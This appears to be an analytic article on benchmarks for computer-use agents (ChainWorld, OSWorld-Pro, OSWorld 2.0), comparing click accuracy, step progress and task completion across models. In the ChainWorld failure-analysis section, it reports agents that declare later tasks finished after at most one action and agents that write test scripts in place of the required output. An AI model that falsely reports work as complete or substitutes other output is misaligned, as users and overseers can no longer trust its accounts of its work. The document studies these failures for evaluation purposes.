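Small models trained to work alone often click well but still fail most tasks. Apple's *Ferret-UI Lite* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that can run on a user's device. The model scores 91.6% on ScreenSpot-V2 and 53.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro but finishes only 19.8% of OSWorld tasks. Jedi-7B does about as well on ScreenSpot-V2 and considerably worse on ScreenSpot-Pro, yet an agent that combines it with o3 finishes 51.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks.

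UI-TARS-1.5-7B is a closer comparison because it was also tested on OSWorld-Verified. It scores 64.2% on OSWorld-G-Refined, almost the same as Jedi-7B's 63.8%. Working alone with a limit of 100 steps, it finishes 27.4% of tasks, while o3 with Jedi-7B finishes nearly twice as many. A developer who looked only at the click scores would expect the two to perform about equally well.

Changing the planner while keeping the grounder has a similarly large effect. With Jedi-7B as the grounder and a 100-step limit, GPT-4o completed 27.0% of tasks on the original OSWorld, and o3 completed 51.0% on the repaired edition. Some of that 24-point gap comes from the repairs, but they added at most about 8 points for the agents that Yang, Li and colleagues list on both editions. The better planner probably accounts for most of the rest.

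### A recorded test that tracks live success

The strongest evidence for recorded tests on the desktop comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*. They recorded people doing 22,625 tasks on their own computers, averaging 18.6 steps per task, and used some of the recordings to build a test called AgentNetBench. It scores complete steps and accepts several correct actions for each step, not only the action the person took.

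When agents are limited to 15 steps, their live success rate on OSWorld is roughly proportional to their step success rate on AgentNetBench raised to a fixed exponent, a relationship known as a power law. If the exponent were 5, for example, raising step success from 70% to 80% would nearly double live success. The simple formula for error compounding, pⁿ, is also a power law, where p is the step success rate and n is the number of steps. We would therefore expect this kind of curve if live success depended mainly on avoiding errors at each step.

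Accepting several answers removes much of the unfairness of tests such as Mind2Web, where GPT-4V lost credit for choosing a link that led directly to the right page. In terms of the *GUI-Libra* theorem, this moves valid alternatives out of η, which a recorded test can't measure, and into the recorded score M. Models that tend to take different valid routes can then get similar scores, which should make comparisons between model families more reliable.

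The 15-step limit makes the live test more like the recorded one. An agent with so few steps has little time to explore or undo mistakes, so it does best if it chooses correctly the first time, which AgentNetBench also rewards. With more steps, recovering from mistakes can change the results. Raising the limit from 15 to 100 helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 much more than it helped GPT-4o with Jedi-7B, which gained only about 4 points. A recorded score that predicts success well at 15 steps may therefore predict it less well at 100.

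Wang and colleagues trained their agents to recover from mistakes by adding written reasoning to the recordings to point out earlier errors and adjust the plan. They describe this as an important source of their agents' improvement. AgentNetBench can give only limited credit for recovery because it is a recorded test.

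## ChainWorld: the same OSWorld tasks joined into sequences

An agent that finishes most OSWorld tasks may still struggle to do several in one session. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, June 2026) tests this by joining existing OSWorld tasks into 347 chains of two, three or four tasks. OSWorld's original scripts still score each task, and the buttons and menus are the same as in the separate tasks. Chaining therefore makes the work longer without making the targets harder to click.

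### How ChainWorld joins tasks

Joining tasks at random would break many of them. OSWorld starts each task from a snapshot, a saved state of the virtual computer, and two tasks may need different snapshots. The first task may also close a program or overwrite a file that the second needs.

Siu and colleagues therefore rated how well each task could follow each other task. They rejected a pair if the two tasks' snapshots differed, or if the first task shut down a program and nothing restarted it. A pair lost points for likely interference, such as changes to the same browser data, and gained points if both tasks used the same application or if one created a file that the other used.

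A search program assembled chains from compatible pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether one person could plausibly have requested all the tasks in a chain, and rejected 9 of 389 chains. A last check covered each chain as a whole, because the first task can interfere with the third even when neighbouring tasks are compatible. If a chain failed, the program dropped tasks from the end and tried again, which produced 148 of the final chains.

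The finished set has 119 chains of two tasks, 94 of three and 134 of four. It uses 189 of the 361 OSWorld tasks that don't need Google Drive, and those 189 appear between five and six times each on average.

### All at once or one at a time

Each agent attempted every chain in two forms. In one, the prompt lists all the tasks in order, and the agent gets a total of 75 steps times the number of tasks (300 for a chain of four) to divide among them as it likes. In the other, the agent receives one task at a time, with up to 75 steps for each, and the desktop stays as the previous task left it. In both forms, the agent completes a chain only if it succeeds at every task.

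| Model | Tasks finished, all at once | Tasks finished, one at a time | Chains finished, all at once | Chains finished, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 63% | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 50% | 11% | 17% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 23% | 41% | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 23% | 3% | 2% |

GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so current models may do better. Each agent ran each chain once in each form. GPT-5.5's 31% has a 95% confidence interval of about five points either way, which reflects the choice of chains but not the variation between runs. The first three models finished more chains when they got tasks one at a time, and the gain is too large to be chance. Gemini shows no such gain.

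GPT-5.5's task success differs by 14 points between the two forms. Its ability to locate a button presumably doesn't depend on how many tasks the prompt contains, so a click test would miss whatever causes the difference.

Part of the difference may come from when the scripts check the results. When the agent gets all the tasks at once, the scripts run at the end, so the agent loses credit if its work on a later task damages an earlier result. When it gets the tasks one at a time, each script runs as soon as the agent finishes that task, so later damage doesn't affect the score. The starting screen also differs, because giving the agent all the tasks at once means setting up the files and windows for every task before it begins.

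Splitting up a request doesn't always help. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took single tasks, such as writing a function or a database query, and revealed their requirements over several messages. Average performance across 15 models fell from about 90% to 65%. The models guessed at missing details and then relied too heavily on their early answers. In ChainWorld, each message contains a complete task, so the agent has less reason to guess.

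### How much multiplication explains

The formula for independent steps also works for whole tasks. If GPT-5.5 has a 49% chance of finishing each task, it should finish 24% of two-task chains, 12% of three-task chains and 6% of four-task chains, or 14% on average. Siu and colleagues don't make this calculation, but their task rates allow it for every model:

| Model | All at once, predicted | All at once, observed | One at a time, predicted | One at a time, observed |
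|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 15% | 27% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5% | 11% | 15% | 17% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 2% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The predictions give equal weight to the three chain lengths. Weighting each length by its number of chains lowers the figures for GPT-5.5 by less than half a point.

In seven of the eight cases, the prediction is within about four points of the result. Multiplying an agent's completion rates for tasks inside a chain therefore explains most of the gap between its task and chain completion rates.

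The observed rates tend to be higher than the predictions, most clearly for Opus with all tasks at once. Clustered failures can cause this, as they can with single steps, but in chains unequal task difficulty can make the observed rate either higher or lower than predicted. Suppose an agent finishes easy tasks 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and there are equally many of each. Squaring its average rate of 50% gives a predicted completion rate of 25% for two-task chains. The agent would complete 41% if half the chains contain two easy tasks and half contain two hard ones, but only 9% if every chain pairs an easy task with a hard one.

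Failures also cluster if failing one task causes the agent to fail others, for instance because it spends all its steps on the first. The calculation can't distinguish this from unequal difficulty, since both produce the same pattern in the scores.

The close match for GPT-5.5 is also partly luck, because errors in opposite directions nearly cancel in the average. When given all tasks at once, it finished 24% of two-task chains, 4% of three-task chains and 13% of four-task chains. Multiplying per-task success rates predicts the two-task result, but the three-task result is 8 points below the prediction and the four-task result is 7 points above it. GPT-5.5 would need a per-task success rate of about 60% for multiplication to predict the four-task result.

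Siu and colleagues suggest that the mix of tasks may explain the uneven pattern. Only 18% of the three-task chains stay within one application, compared with 34% of the two-task chains and 31% of the four-task chains. Other models followed the expected decline more closely. Opus fell from 17% on two-task chains to 5% on four-task chains, and Kimi fell from 13% to zero.

### Why agents finish fewer tasks inside a chain

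OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists OSWorld-Verified scores of 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 78.0% for Opus 4.7. At 78.7% per task, GPT-5.5 would complete about half of the chains. It completed 31% or 15%, depending on the form, because its success rate on individual tasks was lower inside chains than the published score, a drop that multiplying per-task rates can't explain.

Chaining may not explain all of the drop. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting in its own research environment, and Siu and colleagues used a different harness. The mix of tasks in the chains also differs from that of OSWorld as a whole. The Chrome snapshot accounts for about a fifth of OSWorld tasks but only 8% of chains, while four tasks with a VLC media player snapshot led to 18 chains. Siu and colleagues didn't run the 189 tasks separately in their own harness, so nobody knows how much of the drop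 chaining caused.

A phone benchmark does have a matched comparison. In *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System*, Guo, Miao and colleagues (2025) gave agents the same work either as one long instruction or as separate instructions written by a person. On tasks that simply joined smaller tasks together, an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded 55% of the time with the long instruction and 70% with the separate ones. UI-TARS-7B went from 10% to 45%. With only about 20 such tasks, the GPT-4o agent's 15-point gain could be due to chance, but UI-TARS-7B's 35-point gain is less likely to be.

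Long instructions also hurt agents that don't have to find anything in an image. In *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*, Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023) joined two to eight simple web tasks for agents that read the page's code. One agent using GPT-3.5 finished 90.6% of the simple tasks but 28.7% of the joined ones. Multiplying the simple-task success rate once for each part would give 45% even if every joined task had eight parts, and most had two or three.

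When Furuta and colleagues reworded the instructions to name the later task first, as in "do B after doing A", the same agent's success rate fell from 28.7% to 19.2%, even though the order of the work was unchanged. The agents in this study often skipped necessary steps, which suggests that they lost track of parts of the instruction.

Newer reasoning models showed a similar weakness on text problems. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) put several mathematics problems into one prompt. DeepSeek-R1 solved 82% of a set of competition problems when given one at a time and 52% when given two to five together. Its accuracy on easy school problems stayed at 96%. If computer-use agents behave the same way, giving them several tasks at once should lower their success rate most when the individual tasks are difficult.

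These results fit the gap between ChainWorld's two forms better than the gap between the published scores and the one-at-a-time results. An agent that gets one task at a time doesn't have to keep track of a long list, but it still has to work with a longer history and whatever earlier tasks left on the desktop.

### How the chains failed

Siu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to assign one main cause to each of 320 failed runs, 40 for each model in each form, based on excerpts from the logs. They then used GPT-5.4 to recheck 96 unclear cases.

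| Main cause of failure | All runs | All at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss: relevant output with a wrong value or format | 60% | 72% | 47% |
| Fragmented progress: several tasks begun, none finished | 15% | 7% | 22% |
| Fixation on the first task | 10% | 8% | 12% |
| Giving up in later turns | 8% | 1% | 15% |
| Writing test scripts instead of the required output | 3% | 6% | 1% |
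| Software or set-up failure | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| Other | 1% | 2% | 0% |

The small share of software and set-up failures suggests that the compatibility rules mostly worked.

Near misses can have several causes. An agent might produce a spreadsheet with one wrong cell because it clicked the wrong row, misread the request or forgot a condition. The scoring script might also reject an acceptable answer. If scripts wrongly rejected 3% of correct results, a flawless agent would pass only 89% of four-task chains. The large share of near misses therefore doesn't show whether more accurate clicking would help.

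The next three categories mostly concern how an agent manages its work, and together account for a third of the failures. An agent that gives up takes at most one action on a later task before declaring it finished. When tasks were given one at a time, giving up was the main cause of 30% of Gemini's failed runs and 22% of Opus's, but only 2% of GPT-5.5's. A clear new instruction helps only if the agent acts on it, which may be why Gemini completed no more chains this way.

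Most of GPT-5.5's failures were near misses (88% when it was given all tasks at once and 72% when it was given one at a time). It usually produced something relevant, so scoring with partial credit would make it look much better than chain completion does.

### Do joined tasks resemble real work?

Chains of loosely related tasks resemble one part of office work, since people often have several small jobs to do in a session. In *CORPGEN*, Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026) argue that the hard part of such work is managing many unfinished tasks at once as priorities change. ChainWorld covers little of this because its tasks come in a fixed order.

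The evidence on heavier workloads is limited. In Jaye and colleagues' test, OpenAI's computer-use model finished 2 of 12 tasks (16.7%) and 4 of 46 (8.7%). With so few successes, the lower rate could easily be due to chance. *The Agent's First Day* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated workplace, reports that Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 50% with two tasks to 36% with six, though a weaker model's rate rose slightly.

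ChainWorld's chains are less natural than tasks that people write from scratch, by Siu and colleagues' own measure. Opus 4.7 rated how naturally each chain would read as one person's session, on a scale from 1 to 5. The chains averaged 3.4, while 370 long desktop prompts written by people averaged 4.5. Opus is an imperfect judge because it also helped build the chains and was one of the agents tested.

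Requiring every task to succeed is also harsh when the tasks are unrelated, because a person who asks for four separate errands and gets three done has most of what they wanted. Here, GPT-5.5's task success rates of 49% and 63% describe its usefulness better than its chain success rates of 15% and 31%.

The all-or-nothing score makes more sense when each part depends on the last, as when an agent prepares figures, puts them in a report and sends it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) uses tasks of this kind and rules out "the concatenation of unrelated subtasks" as a source of difficulty. ChainWorld's rules favour chains in which one task uses a file from another, but don't require them.

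Tasks can be harder when one needs information from another, a difficulty that loosely joined tasks leave out. In Guo and colleagues' phone tests, giving the GPT-4o agent separate instructions raised its score by 15 points when the tasks were independent. When one task needed information from another, the gain was 33 points, from 60% to 93%. A person had prepared the instructions, so the agent no longer had to work out how the parts fitted together or keep track of what to carry over.

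## OSWorld-Pro: agents with similar steps and different results

ChainWorld's scripts record which tasks in a chain an agent finished, but not how far it got in the others. OSWorld-Pro, a benchmark that a team at NVIDIA released in September 2026, divides each long desktop task into subgoals and rates every step by whether it moved a subgoal forward. It therefore measures single steps and whole tasks in the same runs, whereas most of the comparisons so far were between a recorded test and a live one.

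### How OSWorld-Pro scores a run

The benchmark has 305 tasks, which use 3.45 applications on average. The tasks have 2,814 subgoals in total, or about nine each, and the agent has to meet each task's subgoals in order. In one task with 13 subgoals, the agent prepares a quarterly business review consisting of a workbook with a chart, a written report with a table of the workbook's figures, and a presentation that reuses the chart. If the agent never makes the chart, it can't put it on a slide later.

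To build the benchmark, people gave each step of recorded runs four labels: which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress towards it, and whether the step completed it. The 67,264 labels cover about 16,800 steps. If the next subgoal is to add a slide, clicking the New Slide button both makes progress and completes the subgoal. Checking a slide that is already correct usually doesn't count as progress. A subgoal is infeasible if something in the environment, such as a bug or a missing file, makes it impossible.

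The NVIDIA team uses a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label new agents' runs. It reads a whole run at once, including the screenshots and the agent's written reasoning. It agrees with people on 94.1% of subgoals, while independent human reviewers agree on 95.6%. It also ranked four Claude models above itself, so it doesn't seem to favour its own runs. An agent finishes a task if it completes every feasible subgoal. The team ran each of 14 models once on every task, at the highest reasoning setting and with a limit of 250 steps.

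### Nearly equal steps, very unequal results

Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, made progress on almost the same share of their steps. The table also includes GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen 3.8 27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that made progress | 80.7% | 80.0% | 78.9% |
| Clicks that made progress | 86.3% | 82.7% | 86.9% |
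| Feasible subgoals completed | 91.0% | 54.9% | 93.1% |
| Tasks finished | 76.7% | 32.1% | 74.8% |
| Average steps per task | 98.8 | 48.5 | 53.3 |
| Average steps on a completed subgoal | 8.7 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Average steps on a feasible subgoal it failed | 18.9 | 12.3 | 8.2 |

Opus finished 136 more tasks than Qwen, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A developer who saw only the first two rows would expect the two agents to do about equally well.

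The step counts suggest that Qwen never started much of the work. In an average task, it completed about five subgoals and missed about four. The completed subgoals took about 6.3 steps each, or 32 of its 48.5 steps. The other 17 or so were enough for only one or two failed attempts at 12.3 steps each, so it probably never began the remaining two or three subgoals. The pattern was similar in the runs that people labelled, where agents missed about 35% of the subgoals and never attempted two-thirds of those they missed.

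GPT-5.6 Sol took only about five more steps per task than Qwen but finished more than twice as many tasks, so short runs alone can't explain Qwen's lower completion rate. Sol completed each subgoal in fewer steps. At its usual pace, Qwen would have needed about 58 steps to complete all nine subgoals, even without failed attempts.

These averages don't show why Qwen's runs ended when they did. The agent may have wrongly judged the task complete, or it may have detected that it was stuck and stopped. Failure can also lower the step count, since an agent that can't get past the fourth subgoal takes no steps on the ninth. Evidence from other benchmarks makes the first explanation plausible. Among the genuine failures in Qian's audit of 150 failed runs, errors in planning and in checking the results of actions were more common than errors in carrying out actions or locating targets.

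In the human-labelled runs, agents also made some progress on 8.4% of subgoals without completing them, spending an average of 18.7 steps on each. They made no progress on only 1.1% of subgoals that they attempted and could have completed. An agent can therefore take many productive steps on a chart that ends up with the wrong data.

Success on shorter tasks didn't predict Qwen's result either. Alibaba's Qwen team reports 84.3% for its model on OSWorld-Verified, above the 78.0% OpenAI reports for Opus 4.7. On OSWorld-Pro, Opus leads by almost 45 points. Different teams ran the OSWorld-Verified tests, but different harnesses are unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

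Across all 14 models, the share of steps that make progress has a correlation of 0.78 with the share of tasks finished. Without Qwen 3.8 27B and its predecessor, Qwen 3.6 27B, the correlation is 0.97. Qwen 3.6 27B made progress on 65.4% of its steps, more than two much larger models, Kimi K3 (54.5%) and MiniMax M3 (49.7%). Yet it finished only 10.2% of tasks, compared with 39.3% for Kimi K3 and 28.9% for MiniMax M3. Removing outliers after seeing the results inflates the correlation. Still, the progress rate ranks most of these models well but badly misranks two closely related ones, both of which had short runs.

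### Which steps count

The OSWorld-Pro judge rates each model on the screens that model reached by itself, whereas a recorded test shows every model the same screens. One advantage is that Ross and colleagues' better bound on error compounding depends on the error rate in the situations a model reaches by itself. But it also means that two models' progress rates are based on different screens.

Suppose every agent makes progress on 90% of steps in the first half of a task and 70% in the harder second half. An agent that always stops halfway scores 90%. An agent that reaches the end scores 80%, even though it is just as good in the first half and much more useful. OSWorld-Pro's later subgoals often build on earlier ones, so they may well be harder, and Qwen reached fewer of them than Opus did.

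Giving up early also limits how much failed attempts lower an agent's progress rate. An agent that spends 50 steps failing to insert a table adds up to 50 unproductive steps to its record, while one that quits after five adds at most five. Opus spent about 50% more steps than Qwen on feasible subgoals that it failed to complete, which would have lowered its progress rate relative to Qwen's.

The progress rates also exclude steps aimed at infeasible subgoals. In the human-labelled runs, 59.8% of all steps made progress. About 85% of the subgoals that agents worked on were feasible, so excluding steps on the others would raise the rate to roughly 71%. Claude Sonnet 5 spent an average of 39.8 steps on each infeasible subgoal it attempted, and none of these steps count towards its 85.5% progress rate. If an agent makes a subgoal infeasible by its own mistake, such as deleting a file it needs,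 the rate could also exclude the steps it wastes afterwards.

### Most unproductive steps do little harm

Claude Opus 5 finished 75.7% of its tasks, averaging 76 steps per task and making progress on 86.5% of its steps. If each step had an independent 86.5% chance of making progress and a single unproductive step ruined the task, it would have finished about 1 task in 60,000.

At 76 steps, a 75.7% success rate implies about a 0.4% chance of a fatal error per step. Opus 5 was unproductive on 13.5% of steps, so only about 1 in 37 of those steps can have been fatal. In the recovery formula, this corresponds to repairing 97% of errors. The true recovery rate could be lower, because many unproductive steps, such as looking over finished work, aren't errors.

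In one run, Opus 5 went 59 steps without making progress on a subgoal. The NVIDIA team gives this as an example of how inefficient an agent can be even when it completes everything. The 250-step limit leaves room for such detours, but 59 steps would be more than half of OSWorld's usual limit of 100.

### Missed subgoals cluster in a minority of tasks

Multiplying success rates also fails to predict task completion when the rates are for subgoals instead of steps. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of feasible subgoals, and tasks have 9.2 subgoals on average. If its failures were independent, it would have finished about 52% of tasks (0.931⁹·²), but it finished 74.8%. Short tasks are easier to finish, but allowing for differences in task length raises the prediction only to about 55%.

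Sol missed roughly 190 subgoals, all within 77 of the 305 tasks, or about two or three per failed task. If the misses had been scattered at random, nearly half of the tasks would have failed. Opus 5's misses were even more clustered. It missed about 400 subgoals but failed three fewer tasks than Sol. Opus 5 therefore scores slightly higher on binary completion, although Sol would lead by 7.5 points under partial scoring.

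In ChainWorld, by contrast, multiplying the success rates of the individual tasks gave roughly the observed success rates for whole chains. ChainWorld's tasks are mostly unrelated, so an agent that fails one can still succeed at the next. In OSWorld-Pro, failures cluster because the subgoals are ordered, and an agent that can't complete one may never get to the rest.

A simple model shows how much this could explain. Suppose that the agent completes each subgoal with probability c if it has completed all the earlier ones, and that its run ends at the first failure. It then finishes cⁿ of tasks with n subgoals, and the average share of subgoals it completes is

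(c + c² + … + cⁿ)/n

The last column of the table gives the share of subgoals each model should complete when c is set to match its task success rate. The NVIDIA team didn't calculate the values of c or these shares.

| Model | Tasks finished | Tasks predicted from independent subgoals | Subgoals completed | Subgoals predicted if runs end at the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 52% | 93.1% | 85% |
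| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 42% | 91.0% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 24% | 85.6% | 86% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 0.7% | 58.0% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 32.1% | 0.4% | 54.9% | 56% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 0.3% | 52.5% | 54% |

The second model's predictions are within about four points for every agent except Sol, which completed more subgoals than predicted. Sol may have kept going after some failures, or failed mostly near the end of tasks.

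On this account, c is about 97% for Opus 4.7 and 88% for Qwen 3.8 27B. The nine-point difference per subgoal grows to 45 points per task, so errors do compound in OSWorld-Pro, but over subgoals the agent couldn't complete rather than steps that made no progress. The fit doesn't prove that runs ended this way, because the figures could be similar if some tasks were easy throughout and others hard throughout.

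### Clicking and dragging

For some models, basic mouse work is still an obstacle. The table shows how often each type of action made progress.

| Model | Clicks | Drags and pointer moves | Keyboard | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.7% | 51.6% | 79.3% | 32.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% | 39.3% |
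| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 28.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 29.6% | 11.3% | 41.4% | 16.7% |

MiniMax M3 is the clearest case of weak grounding. Its keyboard actions made progress twice as often as its clicks, and the NVIDIA team saw it miss simple targets, such as a window's close button. It used 21.2 steps per completed subgoal and averaged 201 steps per task, so many of its runs must have come close to the 250-step limit. Better grounding would probably help this agent a great deal.

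Oddly, though, the same model finished 75.2% of tasks on OSWorld, where it must have clicked reasonably well. OSWorld-Pro's less familiar programs and desktops may have targets that are harder to click. A fault in how the harness converts the model's coordinates would also look like poor clicking.

Kimi K3's low click rate is harder to interpret because its keyboard and scrolling rates are also low. It appears to put several actions into one step, so one bad action could spoil a step that also contains good ones. Kimi K3 finished 22 more tasks than Qwen 3.8 27B, even though its clicks made progress about half as often. That lead is suggestive but could be due to chance.

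An accurate click that opens the wrong menu counts as making no progress, just as a click on empty space does, so these rates don't measure grounding accuracy.

All 14 models did worse at dragging and moving the pointer than at clicking. Pillai and colleagues similarly found that models had more trouble recognising past drags than past clicks. In OSWorld-Pro, the best rate was 76.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Drags matter a lot for tasks such as resizing a picture, but they have little effect on most overall scores because agents rarely use them. In the human-labelled runs, clicks of various kinds made up 60% of actions, and moving the pointer without clicking made up 2.3%.

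Claude Opus 4.8 was more accurate with the mouse than Opus 4.7 but finished only three more tasks. Accuracy rose by 6 points for clicks, by 33 points for drags and pointer moves, and from 80.7% to 89.6% for all steps. Opus 4.8 completed a smaller share of subgoals, 86.7% compared with 91.0%, but its runs were a third shorter, averaging 67 steps instead of 99. The two models differ in other ways too, so the shorter runs may not be due to mouse accuracy alone. A user would notice the time saved, which neither click accuracy nor task success measures.

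### Unfamiliar Linux desktops

OSWorld runs on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with the GNOME desktop. OSWorld-Pro divides its tasks into three groups. Tasks in the first use rare applications, tasks in the second require at least four applications, and tasks in the third run on other versions of Linux or with other desktops. The published percentages imply 117, 109 and 79 tasks respectively.

| Model | Rare applications | Four or more applications | Other Linux systems |
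|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.1% | 70.6% | 78.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.6% | 80.7% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.1% | 81.7% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 66.7% | 58.7% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 43.6% | 33.9% | 12.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 40.2% | 30.3% | 10.1% |

All six open-weight models did worst on the other Linux systems. Qwen 3.6 27B finished none of the 79 tasks and Qwen 3.5 122B finished one. Although the tasks differ between groups, GPT-5.6 Sol did at least as well in this group as in the others, which suggests that these tasks aren't much harder in themselves. The NVIDIA team attributes the drop to developers training mostly on Ubuntu with GNOME, since training on rarer systems has little commercial value.

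These systems account for only a small part of the gap between Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.8 27B. Opus finished 80% of the other 226 tasks, and Qwen finished 39%.

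## OSWorld 2.0: hour-long work across several applications

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 as the successor to its original benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318 steps per task on it, compared with 99 on OSWorld-Pro. The median OSWorld 2.0 task would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld.

### How the tasks work

The 108 tasks include claiming expenses, filling in a visa application, editing a video and rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. They involve 2.44 applications or web services on average, compared with 1.35 in the original OSWorld. This count includes programs that agents chose to open. The instructions and set-up alone require at least two applications in 64.8% of tasks. Most of the others involve long work in one specialised program or on one website.

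XLANG Lab hosts 31 websites for the tasks, including stand-ins for Gmail, Slack and a bank, so every agent starts with the same inbox and transactions. Agents can ask a simulated user questions when a document is missing or two records conflict. In ten tasks, new messages change the requirements during the run.

About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each kind of work from tutorials, documentation and the software itself. Two other people then completed each task to check that it was possible. The tasks have more connected parts than ChainWorld's joined errands, but they aren't a sample of what office workers do. The task times are rough because two annotators each chose a range, such as 10–30 minutes or 2–5 hours, and the lab combined the midpoints.

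Each task has about 27 checkpoints. In a September 2026 talk on *OSWorld 2.0*, project co-lead Mengqi Yuan explained that some checkpoints are worth more than others. Entering a name correctly might earn a little credit, while getting the central fact of the task right earns much more. Scoring depends only on the final state of the computer, so the order of the work doesn't affect it. The partial score is the weighted share of checkpoints that the agent satisfies, and binary completion requires all of them.

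### A reimbursement claim in 493 steps

In one task, a user has attended NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and given a talk at Stanford. The agent has to claim the costs through a website, ExpenseFlow. The benchmark's paper, *OSWorld 2.0*, follows one run in detail:

| Step | Where | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Policy document | Read the account code for each type of expense and the rules for attachments |
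| 97–102 | Email | Opened two Airbnb receipts |
| 139 | ExpenseFlow | Found the user's employee number and cost centre in an old report |
| 249 | Bank website | Checked two flights and two stays against the receipts |
| 274 | Terminal | Ran a script that assembled three supporting documents |
| 290 | ExpenseFlow | Filled in the header of the new report |
| 492 | ExpenseFlow | Submitted the report |

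The agent read the account codes almost 300 steps before it needed them. The employee number was not in the user's request or any email, so the agent had to work out that an earlier report would contain it. One receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a $260.61 service fee, $247.38 in taxes and a total of $2,353.99. An agent could click every target accurately and still submit a wrong claim because it copied the wrong figure.

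ExpenseFlow accepted the report, but the run received a partial score of 0.76 and didn't count as complete. The report had the wrong location for the daily allowance, and a few images were missing from the attachments.

### Results at launch

The table compares four models' scores on OSWorld 2.0 with their scores on the original benchmark, mostly in its repaired edition.

| Model | Original OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0, binary completion | OSWorld 2.0, partial score |
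|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 4.6% | 22.3% |

MiniMax M3 is only 8 points behind Opus 4.8 on the original OSWorld, but it finished 5 of the long tasks while Opus finished about 22. Opus could send several actions in one step and MiniMax M3 could not, but Opus still finished 20 tasks when limited to one action at a time. Opus's lead over GPT-5.5 is about eight tasks and could be due to chance.

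A higher step limit mostly raised the partial scores. Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, publishes a leaderboard for *OSWorld 2.0* with results at three limits. With one action per step, Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 20.3% at 150 steps, 39.8% at 300 and 49.1% at 500. Its binary completion at the same limits was 4.6%, 13.0% and 13.9%, so raising the limit from 300 to 500 steps added nine points of partial credit but only one finished task. GPT-5.5 finished 13.0% of tasks at all three limits.

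### Longer tasks, fewer completions

The paper groups the tasks by how long a person would need:

| Model | Under 45 min (25 tasks) | 45–90 min (21) | 90–137 min (24) | 137–163 min (21) | 163 min or more (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 14.3% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 8.0% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |

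None of the four finished any task in the longest group. That group has only 17 tasks, though, so a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all of them about one time in six.

Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, up to about 137 minutes. If GPT-5.5 were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its 24% success rate on the shortest tasks would drop to about 1% on tasks three times as long. It actually completed 16.7% of the tasks in the 90–137 minute group.

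The gap between the two benchmarks also fits a per-minute failure rate that declines as a task goes on. GPT-5.5 finishes 78.7% of tasks on the repaired OSWorld, where the median length is about two minutes. If its failure rate were constant, it would finish about 1 in 100,000 tasks that are 48 times as long. Under the Weibull curve that led Ord to revise his model, with a k of 0.6, it would finish about 9%. It actually finishes 13.0% on OSWorld 2.0. This comparison is rough because it treats every task as having its benchmark's median length, and the two benchmarks contain different kinds of work.

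Short tasks can also be hard for agents. Of the tasks that would take a person less than half an hour, 44% had an average partial score below 0.3 across five models. Some of these tasks require the agent to judge by eye whether an edited picture or video looks right, which a person can do at a glance.

### Why the partial scores are so much higher

Binary completion is a strict standard when a task has 27 checkpoints, so Opus 4.8's 20.6% could be read as a sign that it usually fails by a single detail.

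Opus 4.8 earned an average of 43% of the credit on tasks it didn't finish. Its partial score was 54.8, of which 20.6 points came from the 20.6% of tasks it finished, since those earn full credit. The other 34.2 points came from the remaining 79.4% of tasks. The reimbursement run, at 76%, was therefore above average for an unfinished task.

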